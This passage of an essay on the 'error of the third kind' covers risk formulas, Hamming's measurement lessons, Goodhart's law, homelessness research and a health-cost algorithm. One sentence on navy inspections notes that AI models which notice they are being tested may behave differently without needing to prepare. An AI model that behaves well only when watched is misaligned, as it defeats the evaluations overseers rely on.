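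P(F) = P(F_I | E)P(E) + P(F_I | not E)P(not E) + P(F_E | E)P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". The first two terms cover technical failures with and without extrinsic factors present, so together they equal P(F_I). The third equals P(F_E), provided that extrinsic failures happen only when extrinsic factors are present. The right-hand side is therefore P(F_I) + P(F_E). But the probability that at least one of two events occurs is

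P(F_I ∪ F_E) = P(F_I) + P(F_E) − P(F_I ∩ F_E)

where the last term is the probability that both occur. Without it, the formula counts a failure with both kinds of cause twice.

Suppose 100 failures occur in 10,000 years of platform operation. Ten have only technical causes, 40 have only human or organizational causes, and 50 have both. The true rate is 1 percent a year. The formula adds the 60 failures with a technical cause to the 90 with a human or organizational cause, which gives 1.5 percent. If every failure had both kinds of cause, the formula would give double the true rate.

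The sum would be correct if F_E covered only failures with no technical cause. The paper describes the third term as failures due "directly" to extrinsic factors, which might mean this. But it mainly argues that technical and human factors interact so strongly that they are almost impossible to separate. If that is right, the overlap is large and the formula needs the missing term.

To measure the error itself, they use the probability that an analyst's formula contains only the first two terms:

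P[P(F)] = P[P(F_I | E)P(E) + P(F_I | not E)P(not E)]

This does not describe the engineers they criticize very well. The first term already includes the technical failures that occur when human factors are present. In the example, the first two terms cover 60 of the 100 failures, so leaving out the third makes the estimate too low by a factor of only 1.7. An engineer who ignored human factors entirely would estimate P(F_I | not E), the rate of technical failure in a system without them, and Bea and colleagues say that no such system exists.

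It is also unclear what the probability refers to. A given risk analysis either contains the third term or does not, which a reader can check, so a probability between 0 and 1 would have to describe a population of analyses. If a researcher randomly sampled 200 risk assessments of offshore platforms and found that 150 had no term for human and organizational failures, the estimated rate of omission would be 75 percent.

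That rate would be worth knowing, and measuring it would avoid the difficulty with Kimball's examples, since the omission is visible in each document whether or not anyone has corrected it. But it would be the rate of only one omission, which the researcher had already decided was a mistake. An assessment could include human factors and still ignore something else, such as whether rescuers could reach the crew. The paper's conclusion notes that researchers already call such omissions specification error or omitted variable bias.

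### Errors in series

Adams and Hester ask how much the choice of problem matters compared with the statistics. They divide the work into formulating a problem, analyzing it and acting on the result. Errors of the third kind can occur in formulation, and errors of the first two kinds can occur in analysis. At the last stage people can take the wrong action or fail to act. A project succeeds only if it avoids all of these errors, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of avoiding each one.

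Suppose a team has a 70 percent chance of choosing the right problem. It has a 95 percent chance of avoiding a false positive, a 90 percent chance of avoiding a false negative, and a 95 percent chance of then acting correctly. Its chance of success is

0.7 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.57

The product is lower than any single factor, so a solution is weaker than its weakest component, not equal to it as Adams and Hester say. With these numbers, perfect statistics would raise the chance of success to about 0.67, while always choosing the right problem would raise it to 0.81.

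The multiplication slightly understates the team's chance of success, because a single test cannot produce both a false positive and a false negative. If the null hypothesis is true, the only error the test can produce is a false positive, and the team's chance of success is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.63. If it is false, the chance is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.60. Each factor must also be the chance of avoiding an error given that the earlier stages went well.

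A bigger difficulty is that the 0.7 for choosing the right problem is invented. Standard procedures give the 0.95 for false positives and the 0.9 for false negatives, and the team might estimate the chance of acting correctly from past projects, if it kept records of what happened. If the true chance of choosing the right problem could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.95, the chance of success could be from 0.24 to 0.77. The model is a good reason to spend time on the choice of problem, but the team can't use it to decide how much time to spend.

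### Who decides which problem is right

Both of the 1974 definitions depend on there being a right problem. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) had argued that there isn't one in social policy. They wrote that a society whose members hold different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so policies on social problems can't be meaningfully correct or false. They called such problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems, where people can agree on what would count as a solution.

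In *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, Dunn gives air pollution as an example. One person accepts pollution as a side effect of a healthy capitalist economy. Another blames managers who seek power and promotion in large bureaucracies, and points out that socialist economies polluted just as badly. A third blames consumers who want powerful cars and air travel. Evidence can settle part of this disagreement. If state-owned factories polluted as much as private ones, private profit can't fully explain the pollution. But people can't determine by measuring the air how much economic growth they should give up to make it cleaner.

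Russell Ackoff, an operations researcher, argued that managers face "messes", systems of changing problems that affect one another, and that an analyst creates a separate problem by cutting it out of a mess. In a passage quoted in *Messy Systems* (Mitroff, 2011), he says that a mess loses its essential properties when somebody takes it apart. He preferred a partial solution to the whole mess over complete solutions to each of its parts. In *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979), Ackoff criticized his own field for its ideas of optimization and objectivity. He had complained more bluntly in a 1972 address, quoted by INFORMS (2009), of "how messes were murdered by reducing them to problems".

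If Ackoff is right, every problem representation leaves out something that matters. Every analysis would then commit the error of the third kind, so the term would no longer distinguish bad analyses from good ones.

Mitroff mostly accepted these points. He and Kilmann wrote that no statistic can identify the correct definition of a problem, so people can only estimate subjectively how likely they are to have the wrong one. They recommended formulating several definitions, debating them, combining their strengths, and including the people whom the decision will affect. More than 30 years later, Mitroff was still advising people never to trust a single formulation of a mess, and to collect formulations from people in very different professions.

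This reply gives up the idea of a problem that is right for everyone, but it leaves open what makes one definition better than another. That depends on the purpose the definition serves. The owners, engineers and crew of Piper Alpha all wanted the platform not to explode. A risk model that ignored most of the ways it could explode was wrong by the standards of the people who used it, and seeing that required no theory of the public good. Every model of the platform would have left something out, as Ackoff says, but only some omissions change the decision.

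The elevator story is less clear than it looks for the same reason. Dunn retells it with an office building, following Ackoff's 1978 version, and concludes that the mirrors were the correct formulation and that all the others were errors of the third kind. That is true if the aim is to stop the complaints. But if employees are losing working time in the lobby, the engineers had the right problem and the mirrors only made people stop mentioning it. Kilmann and Mitroff more carefully say that the right definition in this story may depend mainly on money, and that in other cases morale or public image may matter as well.

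People who share a purpose can make an error of the third kind and can sometimes prove that they made one. When their purposes differ, as with pollution, the right problem for one side may be wrong for the other. A debate can still show them which of their differences are about facts, but it can't settle the rest, and its outcome will depend partly on who was invited.

### Leading other people to the wrong problem

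Some people benefit when others work on the wrong problem. In *Dirty Rotten Strategies*, Mitroff and Silvers (2009) call solving the wrong problem by accident a "Type Three Error" and solving it deliberately a "Type Four Error". The second label adds to the confusion over names because Mitroff and Kilmann had used "Type IV" in 1979 for carrying out a solution badly.

Mitroff and Silvers's main example is American health care. Dan Bednarz's review, *Ethics, Epistemology and “Dirty Rotten Strategies”* (2010), quotes their argument that providing the best care for people who can afford it is a different problem from providing the best care for everyone. They accuse insurers, the American Medical Association and other powerful groups of trying to get the public to accept maximizing profits as the problem worth solving.

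An accusation like this needs evidence about motives, such as internal documents. A health system that serves wealthy patients well and poor patients badly could result from a deliberate strategy or from many people each working on the part of the problem they were paid to solve. The effect on the public is much the same, because answering the first question well does not show how to care for everyone. But the cause matters for the remedy, because Kilmann and Mitroff's debates depend on people with different views being willing to reveal their assumptions, and someone who benefits from work on the wrong problem has a reason to hide theirs.

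## Hamming on measuring accurately the wrong thing

Richard Hamming, the Bell Telephone Laboratories mathematician who invented the error-correcting Hamming codes, saw many engineers make the error of the third kind by solving the wrong problem correctly. He thought accurate measurement often helped to hide the mistake. Late in his career he taught a course on science and engineering at the Naval Postgraduate School in California and turned it into a book. One lecture covers systems engineering, which he described as keeping the larger goals in mind while working on the parts. Another covers how the choice of a measurement affects what happens.

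### The Nike missile

Hamming worked on Nike, an American anti-aircraft missile. At first the goal was to shoot down a single target. According to *Systems Engineering* (Hamming, 2003), slides for the course, the test used one drone flying straight and level at a known altitude.

Once the missile could do this, the engineers began to ask how a battery of missiles should deal with a fleet of aircraft. Suppose ten bombers attack a battery of ten missiles, and each missile has an 80 percent chance of destroying the bomber its crew aims at. If each crew takes a different bomber, two bombers get through on average. If each crew picks a bomber at random, some bombers attract several missiles and others none. Each missile then has an 8 percent chance of destroying any particular bomber, so a bomber survives all ten with probability 0.92¹⁰, or 43 percent, and about 4.3 get through. Even with perfect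 missiles, about 3.5 would get through if the crews still chose at random. Coordinating the crews therefore stops more bombers than perfecting the missile, but a test with one drone can't measure coordination.

Later the engineers asked which cities to defend. Hamming answered that they should defend each target in proportion to the damage the enemy could do there, so that the enemy could not do a lot of damage anywhere while losing few bombers. Suppose 100 missiles can each destroy one bomber, and the enemy has to exhaust a city's missiles before bombing it. The enemy could do 90 units of damage to a large city and 10 to a small one. If each city gets 50 missiles, the enemy can attack the large one and do 1.8 units of damage for every bomber lost. If the large city gets 90 missiles and the small one 10, the enemy does only 1 unit per bomber lost at either. By this stage Hamming saw the missile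 as a way to make the enemy lose bombers for the damage it did.

The drone test was not an error of the third kind when the engineers ran it. They needed to know whether the missile could hit anything, and an easy target was a sensible place to start. Relying on the result to decide that a city was safe would have been an error, but Hamming does not describe anyone doing that. In his book, the question normally changes after a success, because engineers learn more about the problem from each solution. The slides are harsher, contrasting the drone test with the "actual problem" of coordinating many missiles against many planes.

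In the same lecture, Hamming tells a smaller story about a real failure. He ran a differential analyzer, a machine that solved differential equations with electrical circuits, and Bell Labs ordered a second one. The builders wanted to improve it, and he agreed on condition that the changes did not interfere with the operation of the whole machine. Before accepting it, he gave it a standard test, the equation y″ = −y, while a friend complained that he was wasting time. The solution is y = cos t, so y² + (y′)² = 1, and a plot of y against y′ should trace the same circle repeatedly. Small errors become visible as they accumulate. If each loop shrinks the radius by half a percent, the circle is about 5 percent too small after ten loops.

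The new machine failed badly. The builders had greatly improved the amplifiers, but the grounding was now inadequate and current was leaking back through it. They had established that the amplifiers were better, but Hamming needed to know whether the machine solved equations. He discovered the failure by testing the whole machine on a problem whose answer he already knew.

Hamming took from this story the rule that optimizing the components of a system will probably ruin its performance. The story doesn't justify "probably", since a heavier copper ground fixed the fault and the machine kept its better amplifiers. It does give a reason to test the whole system after changing a part.

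### Why accurate measures are tempting

Hamming thought people confuse the accuracy of a measurement with its relevance. According to *You Get What You Measure* (Hamming, 2003), the slides for his lecture on measurement, people tend to choose something they can measure easily and accurately over something harder to measure, regardless of which is more relevant. His example in the book is that schools can easily measure training but not education, so final exams concentrate on training.

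This mistake is easy to make because anyone can check a measurement's repeatability by repeating it, but checking its relevance requires information from outside the measurement. The economist Howard Raiffa noticed the same habit in government. In *Policy Analysis* (1982), he complained that analysts give too much weight to factors they can easily quantify and leave out things like aesthetics and ethical traditions. He thought a subjective ranking on a crude scale might have to do for some objectives. Hamming and Raiffa were both reporting their experience and did not count how often this happens.

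Hamming opened his lecture *You Get What You Measure* (Hamming, 1995) with a story from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Some fishermen examined the fish in their net and concluded that there was a minimum size of fish in the sea. If the net let through anything shorter than 5 centimeters, measuring every fish to the nearest millimeter and catching 10,000 more would only make the fishermen more confident in the wrong conclusion. The engineer in Kimball's particle size case at least knew that his method missed anything below 0.7. The fishermen could discover their mistake by using a finer net. If the smallest fish they caught was then 2 centimeters long, they would know that the 5-centimeter limit came from the first net.

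Intelligence tests gave Hamming a less obvious example. The testers try out a list of questions, keep those that correlate with one another, and give the revised test to a large sample. They then convert each person's rank into a score on a normal distribution. If F(x) is the proportion of people who score below x, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the converted score is

z = Φ⁻¹(F(x))

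On the usual IQ scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, someone who does better than 84 percent of the sample gets 115, and someone who does better than 97.7 percent gets 130. Apart from ties, the converted scores will be close to normal whatever the raw scores look like, even if they bunch at the top or split into two groups. A bell curve in a plot of IQ scores is therefore a result of the conversion and isn't evidence of how intelligence is distributed.

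The conversion keeps everyone in the same order, so it does not change who did better on the test. Whether a higher score means greater intelligence is a separate question, and Hamming objected to settling it by defining intelligence as whatever the test measures. Choosing questions that agree with one another does not settle it either, because they can all measure the wrong thing.

Hamming used the same freedom in his own teaching, where he could get almost any distribution of grades by changing the difficulty of the questions. Equally hard questions would produce many very high and very low marks, while a mixture of easy, moderate and hard ones would produce something like a bell curve. He usually needed to decide who should pass, so he designed his exams to leave little doubt around the pass mark. The distribution of grades was as artificial as the IQ scale's, but it suited the decision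 he had to make.

People can also change what a number means when they pass it on. Hamming saw one level of an organization report what it was capable of doing, and a higher level treat those figures as probabilities. The lower level could not supply probabilities, but the higher level wanted them so badly that it reinterpreted the figures.

### How much accuracy to give up

Hamming wrote that a much poorer measurement may be preferable if it is closer to the goal. A simple model shows how much poorer it can be. Suppose a school wants to know how well its students understand a subject, and call this T. It could have a teacher interview each student, which gives a score X = T + E, where E is random error unrelated to T. The reliability of the interview is the share of the variance in X that comes from real differences between students:

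reliability = var(T) / var(X)

This also equals the correlation between two separate interviews of the same students, if their errors are independent and equally large. Because E is unrelated to T, the covariance of X and T is just var(T), and the correlation between them is

var(T) / √(var(T) var(X)) = √reliability

With a reliability of 0.5, half the variance in the interview scores is noise, but the scores still correlate √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with understanding. Suppose the school also has a test of memorized definitions that has no random error but correlates only 0.4 with understanding. The interview is much better. If understanding and both sets of scores follow normal distributions, the interview puts two randomly chosen students in the right order 75 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the test and 50 percent for guessing.

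Hamming's advice fails if the interview is unreliable enough. The two measures are equally good when the interview's reliability is 0.16, because its correlation with understanding is then √0.16 = 0.4, the same as the test's. If the interview's reliability is only 0.1, its correlation with understanding is about 0.32, and the school should use the test of definitions even though it measures the wrong thing.

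But the school can improve the interview by repeating it. If the errors are independent, the average of k interviews has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of one. Two interviews with a reliability of 0.1 each have a combined reliability of 0.18 and correlate 0.43 with understanding, which is already slightly better than the test. Repeating the test would gain nothing, because it has no random error to average out. The advice therefore fails mainly when the direct measure is very noisy and too expensive or too rare to repeat. A navy can't fight several wars to find out how ready its fleet is.

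The school can also use both measures. The best weighted combination of the test and one interview with a reliability of 0.5 correlates at 0.74 with understanding, compared with 0.71 for the interview alone. Even with the bad interview, the combination reaches 0.48, which is higher than either measure alone.

Consistency sometimes matters more than accuracy. Hamming once replaced a hand method for working out phase shifts in a signal with a computer method. He did not claim that its answers were better, but a colleague pointed out that random human variation had prevented further improvements, and that they could now learn things it had hidden. Suppose a design change shifts the true value by 1 unit. If single readings have a standard deviation of 5 units, the engineer needs 200 readings of each design for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the standard deviation is 0.5 units,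 2 readings of each are enough. A method that always reads 3 units too high is just as useful for this comparison, because the error cancels when the engineer subtracts one result from the other, but only if it is the same for both designs.

In practice, the 0.4 is the hardest number to find. The school can estimate the interviews' reliability by interviewing some students twice, but to learn how well the test tracks understanding, it needs at least a rough measure of understanding. If the errors in the interviews are unrelated to the test, the test scores should correlate about 0.4 × 0.71 = 0.28 with interviews whose reliability is 0.5. Dividing 0.28 by 0.71 recovers the 0.4. A few hundred students who take both would give the school a usable estimate, so in this case it can detect an error of the third kind with ordinary statistics.

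The estimate applies only to the conditions in which the school made it. In the reading program example, pupils with larger vocabularies might well understand more of what they read, so the two scores would correlate highly before the program begins. The program could still raise only the vocabulary score, because a high correlation among pupils does not guarantee that when one score changes, the other does too.

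### When people respond to the measure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments try to use them for control. The more general form of Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to lose its value once people or systems optimize for it.

Hamming's best example is navy inspections. Inspectors examined one feature of a ship at a time on a regular schedule, and the captain prepared for each in turn while largely neglecting the rest. Suppose a ship has ten areas to inspect, and each would score 60 out of 100 if the captain spread the crew's effort evenly. Instead, he raises each area to 90 in time for its inspection and lets the other nine slip to 50. By the end of the year the inspectors have recorded ten scores of 90, but the ship's true average on any inspection day was 54, lower than the 60 it would have had without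 inspections.

The navy then used the reported figures in its war games because nobody would have believed any others. As a result, officers were learning to command what Hamming called an idealized fleet.

The inspectors in this example looked at the right things and measured each area correctly. If they arrived without warning, the captain would have no reason to favor any area, and they would find scores of about 60. Hamming thought that random inspections would help only a little, because news of them gets out. A retired navy captain told him that any air force base commander surprised by an inspection team must be a fool, since he has radar. Random inspections do at least give the commander less time to prepare, but AI models that notice they are being tested may not need time to prepare.

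The fishermen's problem was different, because the fish did not know about the net. Their measure was wrong from the start, and surprise would not have helped. Several of Hamming's other examples fall on one side or the other:

| Measure | Answered question | Intended question | When the gap appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish caught in a net | How small are the fish this net holds? | How small are the fish in the sea? | From the start |
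| Converted IQ scores | How do people rank on this test? | How is intelligence distributed? | From the start |
| Test against one drone | Can the missile hit an easy target? | Can the battery protect a city? | From the start |
| Arithmetic operations per day | How busy is the computer? | How much important computing does it do? | From the start |
| Scheduled inspections | How good is the area the crew just prepared? | How ready is the ship? | After captains responded |
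| Minutes per computer job | How long is each job? | How long is each user's problem? | After users responded |
| Lines of code | How long is the program? | How much useful work did the programmer do? | From the start, then wider |

The entry on operations per day describes Hamming's own mistake. When he first had a computer under his control, he tried to get as much arithmetic out of it as possible, and it took him a little while to see that he should maximize important computing instead.

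The entry on minutes per job comes from a rule he made later. He reserved an hour each morning and afternoon for problems that took three minutes or less. People with ten-minute problems split them into three and had a different person submit each piece, which put more load on the input and output equipment. Job length had been a reasonable guide to problem size until he gave people a reason to split their problems.

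Counting lines of code belongs in both groups. If two programs do the same thing in 100 and 200 lines, the longer one counts for twice as much, whether or not programmers know about the measure. Once managers use it to rate programmers, nobody has a reason to remove unnecessary lines, and some people add more. Hamming partly blamed this for bloated software.

A manager who wants to know which problem she has could apply the measure to work finished before it was introduced. If length was a poor guide to useful work then, she needs a different measure. If it was a good guide then but is a poor one now, she might be able to keep the measure by not telling people when she will use it, or by not attaching rewards to it.

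Goodhart's law can therefore lead to an error of the third kind, but it covers only the case where a question was right until people responded to the measure. A single check before a measure is used can catch the fishermen's mistake, but it would miss the captain's, because he had no reason to change his behavior until the inspections began.

### Who said it

Writers often credit Hamming with saying that doing "the right problem the wrong way" is better than doing the wrong problem correctly. MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics website, lists the quotation without a source. Today in Science History's *Richard Hamming Quotes on Problem* traces it only to a 2003 fiber optics dictionary by Julie Petersen, published five years after Hamming died.

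He may well have said something like it. According to a recollection from 2017, Hamming used a version of the saying at Bell Labs more than 50 years earlier to argue that scientists should program the computers themselves. Professional programmers would have used the machines more efficiently, which mattered when computing cost $600 an hour. Suppose a professional's program took one hour, but 40 percent of the time it solved a problem the scientist did not have. Each useful result would cost $600/0.6 = $1,000. A scientist whose less efficient program took an hour and a half would pay $900 per useful result, provided that it always solved the right problem. Hamming's book confirms that he wanted scientists to use the machines directly, and that he expected this to reduce the total amount of computing they did but increase the amount that was valuable.

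The popular sentence is second-hand, though the idea is certainly Hamming's. The closest wording in the book comes at the end of the chapter on systems engineering, where he writes that he had seen many solutions that "solved the wrong problem correctly", and that systems engineering tries to solve the right problem, "perhaps a little wrongly". He accepted the faults because the engineers could catch them in the next round of design. The slides contain a shorter version, that a poor solution to the right problem is better, but they date from 2003 and refer to Hamming in the third person, so the wording may be somebody else's.

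John Tukey had published a similar thought much earlier. In *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962), he wrote that it is "far better" to have "an approximate answer to the right question, which is often vague" than an exact answer to the wrong question, which people can always make precise. Hand (2023) calls the remark famous. Tukey and Hamming worked together at Bell Labs, so either could have influenced the other.

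Tukey's version explains why good statisticians would choose the wrong question. He was criticizing his field's emphasis on finding the optimal method, which exists only for an exactly stated question. He thought data analysts know their problem only approximately, so their answers can be approximate at best. But "far better" overstates the case. As the school's bad interviews show, an answer to the right question can be so approximate that an exact answer to a related question is a better guide.

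In *Decision Analysis* (1968), Raiffa warns that practitioners too often make errors of a third kind by solving the wrong problem, and he admits that he has done it himself. He credits the term to Tukey, apparently from memory, but this meaning of it came from Kimball.

Raiffa also joked that solving the right problem too late could be an error of the fourth kind. He later described a seminar on where to put firehouses in New York City. Someone in the audience objected that the real problem was preventing fires, which meant improving the housing, and others replied that it was the distribution of income. Raiffa thought the original talk had been reasonable. Hamming agreed that engineers at some point have to stop redefining a problem and deal with it, even though they know the solution will not be the best one.

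## Two health cases: homelessness research and a care algorithm

Mental illness may explain why one resident of a city is homeless and another is not, without explaining why the city has more homeless people than it used to. Schwartz and Carpenter (1999), in *The right answer for the wrong question*, used "type III error" for confusing these two questions, a usage close to Kimball's. A researcher who makes this error looks for the causes of differences among individuals in one population when the question is why populations or periods differ. In the second case, from American health care, the developers of a care algorithm studied the right people but predicted the wrong thing about them.

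### A cause that everyone shares

Suppose a city of 100,000 people has plenty of cheap housing in one year and very little ten years later. In both years 10,000 residents have a serious mental illness.

| | Homeless when housing is plentiful | Homeless when housing is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 residents with a serious mental illness | 200 (2%) | 800 (8%) |
| 90,000 other residents | 90 (0.1%) | 360 (0.4%) |
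| Whole city | 290 | 1,160 |

A researcher with perfect records for every resident in the later year would find that mental illness makes homelessness 20 times as likely. That is correct, but it was also true in the earlier year, and the number of people with a mental illness has not changed, so illness can't explain why homelessness quadrupled. A survey of homeless people would not help either, because about 69 percent of them are mentally ill in both years. The housing shortage caused the increase. The researcher can't find this in the later year's records, because all 100,000 residents lived through the shortage and there is nobody to compare them with.

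The formula for the precision of a comparison leads to the same conclusion. If a proportion p of n people experience a cause, and individual outcomes have variance σ², the estimated difference between people with and without the cause has a variance of

σ² / [np(1 − p)]

When p rises from 50 to 99 percent, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, so the researcher needs about 25 times as many people for the same precision. When p reaches 100 percent, the formula divides by zero, however large n is. Records from one year in one city therefore provide no estimate of the shortage's effect, whereas the school district's larger trial produced a precise estimate, though of the wrong quantity.

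The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had already distinguished the causes of cases from the causes of incidence, the rate at which new cases occur, in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). He compared the blood pressure of middle-aged London civil servants with that of Kenyan nomads. Individuals varied about as much in both groups, and he thought the reasons were mainly genetic, but the whole distribution was higher in London. A complete explanation of why individuals differ would therefore not explain why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads. Rose also pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies of individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

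According to *Historical perspective*, the epidemiologist Leonard Syme taught that the first thing to ask was "what's the question?" He distinguished between asking why one group has a higher rate of disease than another and asking why one member of a group gets sick and another does not. In the 1970s he thought most research in his field pursued the second question.

As a cause of disease becomes more common, it can account for more of the cases but explain less of the variation between individuals. *Epidemiology in a changing world* gives an example in which 20 percent of smokers and 2 percent of non-smokers get lung cancer. If the proportion of smokers rises from 50 to 90 percent, the share of cases due to smoking rises from 82 to 89 percent, but the share of the variation between individuals that smoking explains falls from 8.4 to 2.0 percent. If everyone smoked, smoking would be responsible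 for 90 percent of the cases and explain none of the variation.

Real data can show a similar contrast. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001) describes a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7 percent of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths. Yet 95 percent of those deaths were among smokers. Both figures are possible because most smokers do not die of lung cancer.

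### Obesity and infant mortality

Schwartz and Carpenter also used obesity and infant mortality as examples. They argued that the consequences of the error depend on how the causes of variation within a group relate to the causes of variation between groups.

The causes of a rise in obesity can be almost entirely different from the causes of weight differences between people. Genes may explain much of why one person is heavier than another, but a population's genes barely change in a few decades, so they can't by themselves explain a rapid rise in obesity. A researcher trying to explain the rise could study genetic differences thoroughly and learn little about it.

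An invented example about infant mortality shows that the error can also be harmless. Suppose that in one country 20 percent of babies have a low birth weight. Of these, 50 in 1,000 die, compared with 5 in 1,000 of the other babies, so the overall rate is 14 in 1,000. A neighboring country has a rate of 9.5 in 1,000. If the neighbor has the same death rates at each weight but only 10 percent of its babies have a low birth weight, then birth weight explains the whole gap. A study of individual babies in the first country would have identified the right factor, even though it compared the wrong units.

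But the neighbor might have just as many small babies and better hospitals, with death rates of 34 in 1,000 for small babies and 3.4 in 1,000 for the rest. Its overall rate would still be about 9.5 in 1,000, and birth weight would explain none of the gap. The first country's records would be the same in both situations, so its researchers would have to look at the neighbor's records to tell whether they had made an error of the third kind.

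### Studies of cities and studies of people

By the early 2000s, economists had produced two sets of results about homelessness in the United States that seemed to conflict. Brendan O'Flaherty's *"Causes" of Homelessness* (2002) compared nine studies of cities with three studies of individuals. Rents had a significant effect in eight of the nine city studies, and poverty had no significant effect in the eight that included it. In the individual studies, poverty and mental illness had significant effects and rents did not. The city results suggest lowering rents and increasing vacancies, while the individual results suggest treating illness and reducing poverty.

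The contrast is less clear than O'Flaherty's summary suggests. Mental illness was significant in three of the five city studies that included it. The economist Dirk Early wrote or co-wrote all three studies of individuals, which sampled people from several cities and so included some differences in housing. Early and his colleague Edgar Olsen thought these differences were too few to estimate the effect of housing precisely. O'Flaherty accepted that this mattered, but argued that the two kinds of study would give different estimates even with infinitely large samples.

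He showed this with a deliberately simple model. Some people in each city are at risk of homelessness because of illness, poverty or other personal circumstances. Each city also has a housing shortage of a fixed size. People who are not at risk always find somewhere to live, if necessary by moving in with relatives, so those at risk are last in the queue. If m people are at risk and the city is short of H homes, the number of homeless people is

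h = min(H, m)

Suppose two cities each have 100,000 residents, of whom 5,000 are at risk of homelessness. The first city is short of 500 homes and the second is short of 2,000, so 500 people are homeless in the first and 2,000 in the second. A researcher who compares the cities will attribute the whole difference to housing, because both have the same number of people at risk. A researcher who pools all 200,000 residents will find that being at risk raises the chance of homelessness from zero to 25 percent on average, while living in the second city rather than the first raises it only from 0.5 to 2 percent. Housing looks unimportant in the pooled data because 95 percent of the residents were not at risk. Both results are correct, and more data would not change either of them.

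In the model, the answer to one question can also mislead someone who needs the answer to the other. Suppose the second city spends its budget on treatment, and 1,000 people are no longer at risk. The other 4,000 are still competing for too few homes, and 2,000 of them are still homeless. If the city builds 1,000 homes instead, homelessness falls by half.

The comparison of cities is still not right everywhere. If a city with 5,000 people at risk were short of 6,000 homes, all 5,000 would be homeless. Building 500 homes would not reduce homelessness, because they would go to people who had been living with relatives, but treating 1,000 of the people at risk would reduce it by 1,000. O'Flaherty thought most cities had more people at risk than missing homes, because national estimates of the number of people with severe mental illness, addiction or extreme poverty are far higher than the number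 of homeless people. He also called the model a gross oversimplification. Real housing markets respond to rents and new construction, so a city should not expect exactly one fewer homeless person for each home it builds.

### Whom to help first

Studies of individuals still answer a legitimate question. Suppose an outreach team in the city in the table has time to visit 1,000 residents during the shortage. If it visits only people with a serious mental illness, about 80 of them would otherwise become homeless, compared with about 12 if it chooses residents at random. The team needs to know who is at risk, and it can't learn that by comparing cities. Its work may not reduce the total number of homeless people, however, because in O'Flaherty's model, finding a home for one person at risk leaves one fewer for others.

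Marmot makes a similar point about villages with dirty water. A study of individuals might show that children get sick less often if their families boil the water, which is useful advice, while a comparison of villages might show the need for a clean water supply. Doyle, Furey and Flowers (2006), in *Sick individuals and sick populations: 20 years later*, likewise conclude that the individual and population approaches are fundamentally different and that public health needs both.

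A sound study of individuals can therefore become part of an error of the third kind when someone else uses it. The California Policy Lab's *Health Conditions Among Unsheltered Adults in the U.S.* found that 20 percent of people in street outreach programs had received a diagnosis of serious mental illness in the previous twelve years. Its researchers worried about such misuse and later added a warning against using their survey results to make broad claims about the causes of homelessness, which they attributed mainly to economic pressures. A city can use the 20 percent figure to estimate how much psychiatric care its outreach programs may need, but not to explain why so many people need outreach.

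Each side of this debate accuses the other of asking the wrong question. In a letter about a study of risk factors for long-term homelessness, the social worker Benjamin Alexander-Eitzman argued that dissecting personal characteristics gave no useful information for preventing homelessness, and that researchers had to study people and their surroundings together. In 2026, *Don't Let a Book by Experts Silence Your Common Sense*, an article on the advocacy site Fix Homelessness, made the opposite complaint about a book by Gregg Colburn and Clayton Page Aldern, who had chosen to focus on differences between cities instead of differences between people.

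Neither accusation can be right in general, because the study of risk factors helps a shelter manager decide which new arrivals need the most support, and the book helps a mayor understand why the city has more homeless people than its neighbors.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. These programs are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates in the late 2010s, companies applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools.

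The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all of them insured. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit.

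The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year to predict total medical spending in the next. It did not use race, and it predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, actual spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

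But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. The laboratory results are useful evidence because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how doctors record them.

Both findings can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally sick. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Suppose white patients cost $2,000 for each condition and Black patients cost $1,600. A perfect predictor of cost would give a score of $8,000 to a white patient with four conditions and to a Black patient with five. If the program required a score of $8,000, a Black patient with four conditions would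 miss out with a score of $6,400, and predicting cost more accurately would not help.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine how much each possible reason contributed to the spending gap. Insured patients may still lack transportation, child care or time off work. Black patients may also trust the health system less or receive different treatment. The researchers cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

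### Why the usual checks missed it

The hospital meant to ask which patients most needed the program's help, but the algorithm predicted which patients would cost the most. The industry judged these tools by comparing predicted costs with actual costs, which could not reveal the difference. A 2016 Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, also measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Because the developers and the evaluators used the same proxy, the algorithm could do well in the evaluation however badly it measured need. Stating the estimand would have helped only if someone had then asked whether cost was the right one.

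Doctors' judgment did not correct much of the error either. About 19.2 percent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that selecting patients at random from those with similar scores, at the same enrollment rates, would have given 18.3 percent. The difference was not statistically significant. If doctors had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health from each group of similar scores, 26.9 percent would have been Black.

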